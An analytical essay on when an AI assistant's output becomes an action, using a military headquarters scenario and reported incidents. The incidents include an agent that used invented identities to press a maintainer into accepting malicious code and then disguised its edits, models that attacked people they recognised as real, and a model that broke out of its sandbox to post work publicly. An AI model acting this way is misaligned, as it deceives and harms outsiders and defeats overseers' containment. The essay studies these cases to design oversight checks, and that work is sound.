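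The criterion is only useful if it is applied to the actual connections between a test and the outside world, rather than the intended ones. Those tests were meant to be isolated, so every output would have been part of an exercise, but some of the outputs were actions against strangers. Whether an output counts as an action doesn't depend on the model's beliefs either. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, and another stopped when it reached the same conclusion. That difference matters for deciding how far to trust each model, but both had already changed things outside the test.

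This is Anthropic's own account, and it attributes the incidents more to the harness and its operation than to the models. The company was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The point about connections holds however the blame is divided, and a case at OpenAI strengthens it. Chan (2026) noted in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that its models had hacked another company. According to Anthropic, those models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. The environment was isolated until the models broke out, so even an accurate network diagram can go out of date while an assistant is running.

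A headquarters could make the same mistake. Suppose a brigade practises the river withdrawal on a simulated map, but an administrator has left the message tool connected to the live network. The assistant sends its practice order, and real battalions receive it. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before its tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal its problem sooner. A headquarters could run a similar check before each exercise by trying to reach live systems from the assistant's account.

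### Applying the criterion before execution

This criterion is practical because software can apply it before a tool call runs, without guessing what the model intended or how an officer will react. When the model writes a call, the harness can inspect the tool, the destination and the details. It can look the tool up in a list that administrators have tested, run the call if it only reads data, and hold it if it would change something. If the tool isn't on the list, the harness can treat it as capable of destructive changes, as MCP's defaults do.

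The same simplicity makes the criterion count too much. Correcting a spelling mistake in a private draft changes a file, and sending an order in the commander's name changes the battalions' message queues. The criterion counts both as actions and doesn't rank one above the other. A headquarters that required approval for every state change would have its officers constantly confirming trivial saves. In software, the MCP maintainers report that people who build autonomous agents regard confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxes. The closest thing they found in everyday use to a filter based on these labels is a read-only mode offered by the software platform GitHub, which only about 17 per cent of its users switch on.

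This test also counts too little as action, and the bridge query is only one example. Suppose the officer has told the assistant to forward any report of damage to the northern bridge, and it wrongly judges one report unimportant and leaves it out. A call to forward the report would have changed something outside the assistant, but the assistant made no call, so the harness had nothing to hold or refuse. The battalions may drive onto a broken bridge because the report was not forwarded. To catch the omission, someone would have to compare the reports that came in with the ones the assistant passed on.

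## Whether the output affects third parties

The battalions that drive onto the broken bridge are third parties, because they neither asked the assistant for anything nor set its task. One criterion counts an output as an action if it changes a third party's safety, rights, resources or information. Under this criterion, correcting a spelling mistake in the officer's private draft no longer counts as an action, because it affects no one else. The assistant's failure to forward the damage report still doesn't count as one either.

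The criterion requires a change, but the change need not be harmful. A correct warning that saves a neighbouring unit counts as an action, just as a false one does. Safety also has to include exposure to risk. Otherwise, nobody could classify an output until they knew whether it had hurt someone.

Its appeal is that people may risk what is theirs but not what belongs to others. If the officer lets the assistant reorganise her notes and it makes a mess, she bears the consequences of her own choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its models should behave, relies on a similar idea. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. It also gives less weight to a possible harm when the person exposed has consented, as when a user wants information that could hurt only himself.

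This reasoning needs adjusting for a headquarters, because a large part of a commander's job is accepting risks on behalf of other people. Nobody asks each soldier whether he agrees to cross by the northern bridge. The test is whether someone with authority over the risk has accepted it, and the operations officer using the assistant often lacks that authority.

### Who counts in a headquarters

The soldiers in the battalions are third parties under the wording of the definition. It is better to count them as such and to accept the commander's approval in place of their consent, since their duty to obey leaves them little freedom to refuse. One could argue that they belong to the brigade and that the brigade is the real user. But then an order that sent a battalion over a weak bridge would affect only "the user", and the criterion would exclude the cases it was meant to cover.

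The neighbouring brigade is an easier case because its own commander can accept a risk for it, as can the division commander above both brigades, even though the officer and her commander cannot. No commander can do this for civilians, such as the families who live beside the bridge and the engineers who run the database, because they never joined a chain of command.

The test should count everyone as a third party, including the enemy, even though armies exist to affect the enemy's safety without his consent. Leaving him out would make the test circular. When the assistant relabels the vehicle near the northern bridge, it is deciding whether the people inside are adversaries. If adversaries didn't count, wrongly marking a farmer's truck "hostile" would remove the farmer from the people the criterion protects. Enemy soldiers also keep some rights under the law of armed conflict, such as protection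 once they surrender. An output against an enemy is therefore an action, though someone may be fully entitled to approve it.

### A message and a label

The message to the neighbouring brigade is an action as soon as it arrives, because it gives the brigade's staff information they lacked. They can use the hours in it to keep their own lorries off those roads, but if the hours are wrong, two columns may meet on one road in the dark. The message also affects the withdrawing battalions, whose safety depends partly on how many people know their route.

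Relabelling the contact changes what every unit with the map open sees, and it puts the people in the vehicle in danger without their knowledge. How much danger depends on the rules for opening fire. In *Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes*, which a US Navy training manual reproduces, "bandit" means a positively identified enemy aircraft but does not necessarily imply authority to engage it. Aircrew who use the word that way can identify an enemy and still have to wait for permission to fire. If the brigade's rules let units fire at anything marked "hostile", the assistant has both identified an enemy and cleared units to fire by changing one field. The criterion counts the new label as an action under either set of rules, but judging how serious it is requires knowing which rules apply.

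### The maintainer who refused

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed a case in which an AI agent targeted an outsider mainly by writing to people. The agent was doing a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to find protected data in a simulated network. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

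In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone may propose changes to such a project, and its maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run the code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

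The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the agent's main strategy was social rather than technical, unlike those in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed shortly before. This makes the case a good test of the criterion, because the agent was in form only making a suggestion. A proposed change does nothing to a project until a maintainer accepts it. But the maintainer had not asked for the agent's help, and he had to judge the suggestion while receiving messages from nonexistent people who urged him to accept it. The messages worsened the information he had, even though he made the right decision. If the criterion required harm, whether the same messages counted as advice or action would depend on how alert he was.

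AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within its limits. These conditions matter for estimating how often an assistant might do such a thing, but they don't change how to classify the messages.

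### Can the assistant apply the test itself?

A headquarters might hope that a capable assistant would recognise a third party and stop. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a similar question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by re-running the maintainer incident in simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on shortly before it submitted the malicious code, so that it indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its tool calls, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

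After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone, but it attacked anyway when left to continue. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Part of the problem was that it often concluded, from evidence that fitted a real person equally well, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant.

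Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that real people would be harmed. The result depends somewhat on the question, as the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, though the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested. Even so, a correct answer to "Would this affect an outsider?" is poor evidence that an assistant will hold back.

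The check therefore belongs in the harness, which can hold any message whose recipient is not on an approved list. AISI is making a similar change to its own tests, adding tighter network controls and live monitoring so that containment does not depend on the model's restraint. A recipient list helps less with the shared map, because the call to relabel the contact contains an object number and the word "hostile" but does not identify the people in the vehicle or the units that might fire at them. Applying this criterion therefore sometimes requires a person who can work out whom a call affects, while the boundary criterion needed only a list of tools that change things.

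### A customer who was not a third party

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the person who lost money was the chatbot's own user. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but Air Canada declined to pay.

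The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. It found all five. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

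The chatbot did not act under the third-party criterion, because the person it misled was the user. The tribunal did not need to find that it had acted, since people can bring a negligent misrepresentation claim against someone who only gave wrong information. A headquarters therefore can't assume that calling an output "advice" frees the organisation from responsibility for it. However, the ruling is a limited guide to what an army owes anyone, because the duty of care came from the commercial relationship between a company and its customer.

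The case also shows a gap in the definition of a third party. Suppose a brigade put an assistant on a public website and a civilian asked it which roads were safe. He would be the user, so his safety would not count under the criterion. One fix is to count everyone outside the organisation that deploys the assistant as a third party, but then a plain answer to the person who asked would be an action. The simpler definition still works for staff assistants as long as their users are all officers who know what they are using.

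### The deleted plan

The criterion fails more clearly in a case inside the headquarters, which involves the same kind of deletion that was a counterexample to drawing the boundary by access. Suppose the assistant, unasked, deletes the only copy of the officer's withdrawal plan, which nobody else has seen. No third party has lost anything yet, so the deletion doesn't count as an action under this criterion.

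The battalions will now get their orders late, but if a delay that reaches them through her work counts as an effect on third parties, so does nearly everything that helps or hinders her, including a slow answer to a question. Arguing that the plan belonged to the brigade doesn't help a defender of the definition either, because the loss would then fall on the commander, and the definition also excludes him if he set the task.

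It is a mistake to treat every risk to the user as one she has accepted. She could have agreed to lose the plan, but she didn't. Similarly, in one of Anthropic's comparisons, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more culpable than one who does it on the client's instructions. In both cases the person harmed is the client, who corresponds to the user.

This suggests extending the criterion to effects on anyone who has not agreed to them, including the user. The unrequested deletion then counts as an action. But if she tells the assistant to delete the plan, the same call does not count. The amended criterion would therefore measure whether the assistant had permission. A headquarters needs to know that, but it also needs a record of the deletions it permitted.

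### What "direct" has to mean

Bad advice creates the opposite problem. If the northern bridge collapses under the first heavy vehicle, the recommendation will have led to the crew's deaths. According to a University of Oxford page, the US military used Claude for targeting in the war in Iran. People who have never heard of an assistant can die because a commander followed its recommendation. If such effects count, every recommendation that has consequences when followed is an action.

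The usual reply is that only direct effects count, but "direct" can't mean quick. The officer might follow a recommendation within five seconds, while a message the assistant schedules for dawn reaches the neighbours hours later. "Direct" can't mean involving few causal steps either, because even an ordinary message passes through several computers.

Anthropic offers a more useful contrast between direct harms and harms that "occur via the free actions of a third party". Its example is a locksmith, who is more culpable for breaking into a house than for teaching a class to someone who later breaks into one. In the brigade's case, an effect is direct if nobody has to make a further choice once the output is executed. The recommendation reaches the vehicle's crew only if the officer and her commander adopt it, so it is still advice. The message changes what the neighbours can find out, and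 nobody else has to decide anything first, so it is an action. The test considers what the neighbours can find out rather than what they have read, because otherwise the effect of every message would depend on the recipient's choice to open it.

Anthropic uses the contrast, along with probability, severity and breadth, to weigh harms. It does not use the contrast to define actions, and it wants Claude to avoid harmful statements as well as harmful actions. If the contrast is used as a definition, the third-party criterion relies on the same exception as the boundary criterion, which already had to ignore changes that come about through a reader's choice. The third-party criterion then adds only the question of who is affected.

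The exception is harder to apply when the agent deceives someone. Had the maintainer approved the malicious code, it would have reached the project's users through his choice, and their loss would count as indirect even though the agent had tricked him. One could rule that harm still counts as direct when it passes through a deceived person's choice. But an officer who accepts an honest mistake about the bridge also decides on false information, and treating her case differently would require establishing what the model intended. AISI could not say with certainty when its agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. It is simpler to classify the output by its effect on the maintainer himself, whose information the agent changed without anyone's approval.

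In the case of the relabelled contact, this reading leaves out the people in the vehicle, who have the most to lose. The label directly changes the information available to the units with the map open, which is enough to make it an action. The effect on those in the vehicle doesn't count toward that classification as long as a gunner has to decide whether to fire. If the brigade connects the map to a weapon that fires at hostile contacts automatically, the same tool call directly affects the people in the vehicle, even though nobody has altered the assistant.

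## Whether the effect can be undone

Under the reversibility criterion, an output is an action if people can't undo its effect after the harness has executed it. As long as they can undo it, someone still has a decision to make, much as the officer does after reading a recommendation. For example, changing the vehicle's label on the map back to "unknown" can protect the people inside only if someone does it before a gunner fires.

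This criterion gives sensible answers in two cases where the other criteria did not. Correcting a spelling mistake in a private draft is not an action, because the officer can restore the earlier version. Deleting her only copy of the withdrawal plan is an action, even though no third party has lost anything. However, "undo" can mean restoring the software, repairing the consequences, or repairing them soon enough and easily enough to matter, and many outputs can be undone in only one of these senses.

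### What undoing has to restore

The officer can turn the camera back to the southern bridge in a few seconds, which restores the state of the software, but if an enemy patrol crossed the bridge while the camera was facing north, she can't recover the pictures it would have taken. She may remember the deleted plan well enough to rewrite it in six hours, but that is little use if the brigade leaves in two. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course midway, allows for such cases by counting an action as irreversible if no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive". Compensation here means a later step that makes up for an earlier one, as a refund makes up for a payment.

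In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes by how reversible their effects are. For exact restoration, they require that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that whoever is responsible for the call already has the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The relabelled contact meets the first two requirements if the map software keeps old labels, but it fails the third as soon as another unit sees the new label. The order sent in the commander's name may fail the second as well as the third, since the administrator may have authorized the assistant to send orders but not to cancel them.

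Even restoring the software can do damage if other people have kept working. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi changed a text file as an agent would, added a later edit by someone else, and then tried to undo the first change. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file recovered the original text but erased the later edit. Merging the versions preserved the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

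A shared map has the same problem, because many units update it constantly. Restoring the old map an hour after the assistant relabels the vehicle would erase every contact reported in that hour. Changing only that label back is safer, unless another officer has since confirmed that the vehicle is hostile. If several agents are editing the map, undoing one agent's work may also require coordinating with the others. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises this difficulty for rollback in general.

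### Reachable states

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for good results, had given reversibility a mathematical form before language models could use tools. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to stop an agent from, say, breaking a vase on its way across a room. They measured how easily the agent could get from its present state x back to another state y:

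R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a way of behaving, N is the number of steps it takes to reach y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If γ is 1, R is the best available chance of ever getting back. If γ is smaller, a slow return scores less than a quick one. With γ at 0.9, a guaranteed return scores 0.9 if it takes one step and about 0.12 if it takes twenty. The formula therefore covers both whether the officer can recover her plan and whether she can do so in time.

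It also matters which state the agent should be able to return to. An agent that has to keep its starting state reachable will try to prevent all irreversible changes, including those caused by others. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, such an agent took a dish off a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant so that a hungry customer couldn't eat it. The researchers avoided this by comparing the result of each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. The boundary criterion similarly compares the result of a call with what would have happened if the harness had refused it.

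Judging whether an effect can be undone requires looking ahead, because a vase that an agent places on a conveyor belt doesn't break until it falls off the end. Similarly, a military order sent in error may change nothing outside the message system until the troops move.

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) defined an action's degree of reversibility, including a version that counts only returns to the earlier state within a fixed number of steps. They estimated it from the order of events. If whole vases always come before broken ones, something irreversible probably happened in between. Software can learn such orderings from unlabelled examples.

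*Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the shortcut's fixed time window hides returns that take longer. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, give the example of an object that has fallen out of a robot's reach. Because the object lies still, the scene looks the same forwards and backwards in time, and the method can't tell that the robot is stuck. They instead test for recovery directly, by saving the state of a simulator and searching for a way back. A headquarters can do something similar with its own files, but it has no saved copy of its neighbours or the enemy.

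### A worked example of the recall window

The recall window is the time between an output taking effect and its consequences becoming irreversible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant mistakenly sends the withdrawal order to a battalion, and the troops start moving 10 minutes later. We can treat that moment as the end of the window, since the enemy may then see them and work out the plan. Suppose also that staff notice such errors at a constant rate, after 20 minutes on average.

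A constant rate means that an error nobody has noticed yet is just as likely to come to light in the next minute however long it has lasted. With an average of m minutes, the chance that someone notices within a window of w minutes is

P = 1 − e^(−w/m)

For a 10-minute window and a 20-minute average, the chance of stopping a mistaken order in time is 1 − e^(−10/20), or about 39 per cent, so the troops set off on about three in five mistaken orders.

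| Recall window | Chance that someone notices in time |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 22% |
| 10 minutes | 39% |
| 20 minutes | 63% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |
| 60 minutes | 95% |

If the window is as long as the average time to notice an error, more than a third of errors will be noticed too late, because some take much longer than average. A 90 per cent chance of noticing an error in time requires a window of about 46 minutes. Halving the average time from 20 minutes to 10 helps as much as doubling the window from 10 minutes to 20, so a headquarters that can't delay its troops could try to notice errors sooner.

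These figures are optimistic because they leave out the time it takes to cancel. If the cancellation needs three minutes to reach the battalion, staff have only seven minutes to notice the error, and the chance falls to about 30 per cent. Staff may also never notice some errors. If they never notice one in five, and notice the others at the same rate as before, the original 39 per cent chance falls to about 31 per cent.

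The constant rate is also a simplification. An officer might be most likely to spot a mistake in the first minute, while the sent order is still on her screen, or she might not notice it until the battalion commander calls to ask why he is withdrawing.

The harness could give staff more time to catch errors by holding each order for 10 minutes before sending it. If staff noticed errors at the same rate during the hold as after it, the chance of catching one before the troops moved would rise from 39 to 63 per cent. The rate may be lower during the hold, because the battalion can't question an order it hasn't received. Correct orders would also arrive 10 minutes late, which is a serious drawback if an enemy column is approaching.

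The calculation also shows that outputs sent with the same tool and the same wording can differ in reversibility, depending on how soon the recipient acts. An order may be easy to recall from a battalion that leaves tomorrow and almost impossible to recall from one that is waiting with its engines running. A harness that applies this criterion needs the recipient's timetable or has to assume that there is little time to recall the output.

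### Why information is hard to take back

The officer can delete the message to the neighbouring brigade, but its staff will still know which roads the battalions will use. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) distinguishes deleting the record of a delivered message from removing a draft, which can restore a system's earlier state.

A mistake in a message is easier to repair than a leak. If the assistant gave the neighbours the wrong hours, the officer can send the right ones, and they may have time to change their plans. If it sent the right hours to the wrong people, a correction won't help, and a denial may only confirm that the information matters. The officer could change the route, but then the brigade would have to replan the withdrawal.

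OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which a model built to work by itself for long periods took on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to adjust the learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each training step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to open a GitHub pull request, a public proposal to change the code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened the pull request.

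OpenAI closed the request quickly, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Six later record entries cite it, including one from Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. Closing the request meant the project would not adopt it, but the contestants still knew the method. This leak seems to have done little harm and may have helped the contest. A leaked withdrawal route would be just as impossible to retrieve.

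The bridge query, which the boundary criterion missed, leaks information in the same way. Waghmare and Sufi's software has a rule that would catch it. Once an assistant has read any data in a session, the software assigns the most irreversible class to every later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The officer would then have to approve the query before the agency saw the bridge's name.

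They tested the rule by replaying recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on standard test tasks. In 29 recorded attacks, they could identify the action that served the attacker. The rule would have required approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that requires approval before every change. All 11 extra cases came from treating web requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the other rule.

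That improvement adds little extra burden, though both rules would have triggered more than one approval request per run on average. The result also comes from recorded runs, in which nobody had to answer the requests. A request doesn't help an officer who approves the query without noticing the bridge's name.

### How often agents do something irreversible

The largest count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from the company's public API, through which other developers use its models. Claude classified each call from its context, and about 8,000 of them (0.8 per cent) appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

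A headquarters shouldn't expect the same figure. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files. Anthropic also points out that sampling individual calls gives extra weight to work with many steps, such as repeated edits to a file. An assistant that mostly sends messages to other units would take irreversible actions far more often.

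Having a model make the judgment creates other problems. Claude could read the instructions and conversation that came with each call, but it saw little of the system the customer had built around the model, and it couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, but checks against other data showed that Claude often overestimated human involvement. A deletion can be undone if a backup exists, and whether an order can be recalled depends on when the troops leave, but the conversation that led to the call will often include neither fact.

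People with more information also find the judgment difficult. For *Can You Undo It?*, one of the two researchers reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the researchers' draft list, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. In at least one case, the AI rated a browser search tool as read-only because it missed that the tool could also write its results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, but it is a reason to be careful with a figure as precise as 0.8 per cent.

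MCP's labels don't settle whether an effect can be undone either, because a developer can mark a tool as destructive but can't use the labels to specify how to reverse its effect, who may do so or how long they have. When the pair converted the labels into their five classes, the results differed from their draft list for 118 of 481 tools.

Classifying calls one at a time can also miss a permanent loss. Suppose the withdrawal plan exists in two copies. Deleting either is reversible while the other remains, so an assistant could delete both and each deletion would look harmless on a fixed list of tools. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rebuilding a record of the current state at every turn and looking for a way to reverse the proposed call from that state. If the record covers both copies, the check should find no way to reverse the second deletion.

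### Seriousness instead of a definition

The assistant has still acted if it turns the camera and then turns it back. If the patrol got across the southern bridge in the meantime, an investigator would ask who moved the camera, and the fact that the move was reversible wouldn't answer the question. The criterion would also wrongly count advice as action, because the officer can't unread a recommendation any more than the neighbours can unread a message. Reversibility seems to affect how serious an action is, but it doesn't seem to settle whether an output is an action.

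I think this objection succeeds against reversibility as a definition. It even concedes too much, because reversibility is only part of what makes an effect serious. A "received, thank you" message to the neighbours can't be taken back, but it almost never matters. An order that halts the whole brigade for an hour could be a disaster, even though it is easy to cancel. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in their field, where a penalty based only on whether the agent can return to an earlier state is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. They instead counted how many other states the agent had put out of reach. Waghmare and Sufi likewise say that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of severity.

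A defender of reversibility can reply that a headquarters writing approval rules needs a measure of seriousness more than a definition of an action. Even if it agrees that saving a draft, turning a camera and sending an order are all actions, it must still decide which of them the assistant may do alone. Reversibility gives a usable answer for most routine work. Anthropic uses it this way in the "auto mode" of its coding agent, where a classifier screens actions that could do real damage. Edits to files inside the user's project skip the screening because the user can review them through version control, which keeps a history of changes.

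Strict rules of this kind can make an assistant less useful. Kang and colleagues scored each proposed call from 0 to 1, with high scores for calls that have an exact inverse, lower ones for calls that people can only partly make up for, and zero for calls that affect the outside world. Their software refused any call that scored below 0.8. With this check, four of six models did better at simulated customer service tasks for an airline, but five of the six did worse in retail. The results measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they don't show whether the refusals were worth it. A headquarters could limit the loss of usefulness by sending low-scoring calls to an officer instead of refusing them.

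The reply doesn't apply to record-keeping. If a headquarters logged only the actions it could not reverse, its log would omit camera movements and every edit to a file with a saved history. The headquarters would also lose some of its ability to reverse those actions, since nobody can restore the vehicle's old label without a record of what it was. The assistant may turn the camera without asking, but the harness still has to record where the camera was pointing before.

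## Whether anyone checks the output before acting on it

Under the independent-check criterion, an output is an action if it takes effect without an independent check. An independent check is a review by someone who has the information, time and authority to reject a wrong output, and who rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones. Holding an order for 10 minutes, for example, helps only if someone reads it in that time, can tell that it is wrong and can stop it.

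The boundary criterion counted the recommendation of the northern bridge as advice because a person still had to choose, but it would give the same result for an officer who approves everything. The criterion in this section requires her approval to make a difference, so the recommendations are advice if she tests them before passing them on and actions if she passes them all on unread.

One output can have several effects, and a check may come before only some of them. Suppose the neighbouring brigade independently confirms the hours in the assistant's message by radio before it moves any lorries. The message still disclosed the route as soon as it arrived, and nobody had checked whether it should. That disclosure makes the message an action, even though its recipients were careful.

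### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the assistant. Suppose the assistant misreads the northern bridge's limit as 70 tonnes when it is 40. An officer who compares the recommendation with the assistant's summary of the bridge will find 70 in both. To catch the error, she needs the engineering agency's original figure or an engineer who knows the bridge. A second copy of the same model may misread the figure in the same way, so its agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

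She also needs enough time to get that information. In thirty seconds she can read a sentence about a bridge, but she probably can't reach an engineer. She must also be competent, since an officer with the right figure and a free hour may still not know how a tank transporter spreads its weight over its axles. The last clause of the definition covers competence by requiring that the reviewer, in practice, reject wrong outputs more often than right ones.

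Authority means that a refusal stops the effect. A duty officer who notices the wrong bridge but can only press "acknowledge" has no authority. An officer may also have authority on paper but not in practice, for instance if her commander reprimands her for every delay. Having thirty seconds to object before the harness sends the order anyway is not a check either.

The contact relabelled "hostile" shows that a check can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A gunner who looks at the vehicle through his own sight has information that the map didn't give him. But he may have only a few seconds to use it, and in poor light he may be unable to tell a farmer's truck from a military one. His look is then a weak check on the label, even if the rules leave the decision to fire entirely to him.

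### Measuring the check

A headquarters can measure a check by taking the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and subtracting the share of right outputs that she rejects:

D = (wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs) − (right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs)

Statisticians call the same difference Youden's index when they use it to judge medical tests. A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer who approves everything or rejects everything scores 0, because neither approach separates wrong outputs from right ones.

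Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officers each review the same 200 draft orders, of which 20 are wrong.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 1 of 20 (0.05) |
| Right drafts rejected | 9 of 180 (0.05) | 9 of 180 (0.05) |
| D | 0.75 | 0 |
| Drafts approved | 175 | 190 |
| Wrong drafts among those approved | 4 (2.3%) | 19 (10%) |

One in ten drafts was wrong before the second reviewer saw them, and one in ten of the drafts she approves is wrong. Her review doesn't lower the error rate, so returning one draft in twenty at random would work equally well. She might still look conscientious because she returned ten drafts.

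The share of correct verdicts would be a misleading substitute for D. The second reviewer judges 172 of the 200 drafts correctly (86 per cent), but an officer who approved them all without reading any would score 90 per cent. The first reviewer scores 93.5 per cent, which looks only slightly better than no review, even though she stops four out of five wrong orders.

D counts every error equally, so a reviewer could score well by catching wrong map references while missing wrong bridges. To calculate D, a headquarters also has to know which drafts were wrong, and it may never find out whether a rejected route was wrong if no battalion tried it. It could plant known errors in drafts during exercises, provided they are as hard to spot as real ones.

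Twenty wrong drafts are also too few for a precise estimate, and the first reviewer's long-run rate of catching errors could plausibly lie anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. The definition is also very easy to meet, since any value of D above zero satisfies it. A reviewer who rejected 2 of the 20 wrong drafts and 9 of the 180 right ones would pass with a D of 0.05. A headquarters would want a higher minimum than that, and would want it to be higher for orders than for meeting notes.

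### Four official versions of the test

Courts and regulators have asked related questions about software, though none of them calculates D.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use the scores when deciding on loans. European data protection law restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was the kind of decision the law covers. The difficult question was whether the score itself was a "decision", since the bank, not SCHUFA, turned the customer down.

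In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a score could count as an automated decision. The law firm Michalsons reports that this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The CJEU therefore classified one organisation's output by how another organisation used it. It left the referring court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring.

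According to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the evidence of strong reliance was that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU took this from the referring court's description of what banks do. Frequent agreement suggests that nobody checked, but doesn't prove it. If only two of the 200 draft orders had been wrong, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99 per cent of them, and a careless one might have approved them all. To tell the two reviewers apart, a court would need to know what happened when the score was wrong.

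The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks instead whether the output can be checked. Under US law, software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The fourth is that the software is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The FDA interprets this condition in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from three weeks earlier.

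The guidance recommends that developers identify the software's inputs, explain its method in plain language, describe the data behind it and report how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the clinician when a patient's data is missing or corrupted, without giving too much detail. In some cases, developers may have to test whether users can review the advice in practice. The guidance's examples assume the clinician has "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence.

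Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition even if it explains its recommendations well, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency used to discuss urgency under a different condition, about whether software supports a clinician with recommendations. The agency now treats lack of time as an obstacle to independent review, but it still hasn't specified when a decision is "time-critical".

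The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This policy covers software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, for example, but not software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. By the same reasoning, recommending only the northern bridge could still be advice, but the thirty-second limit would count against treating it as advice.

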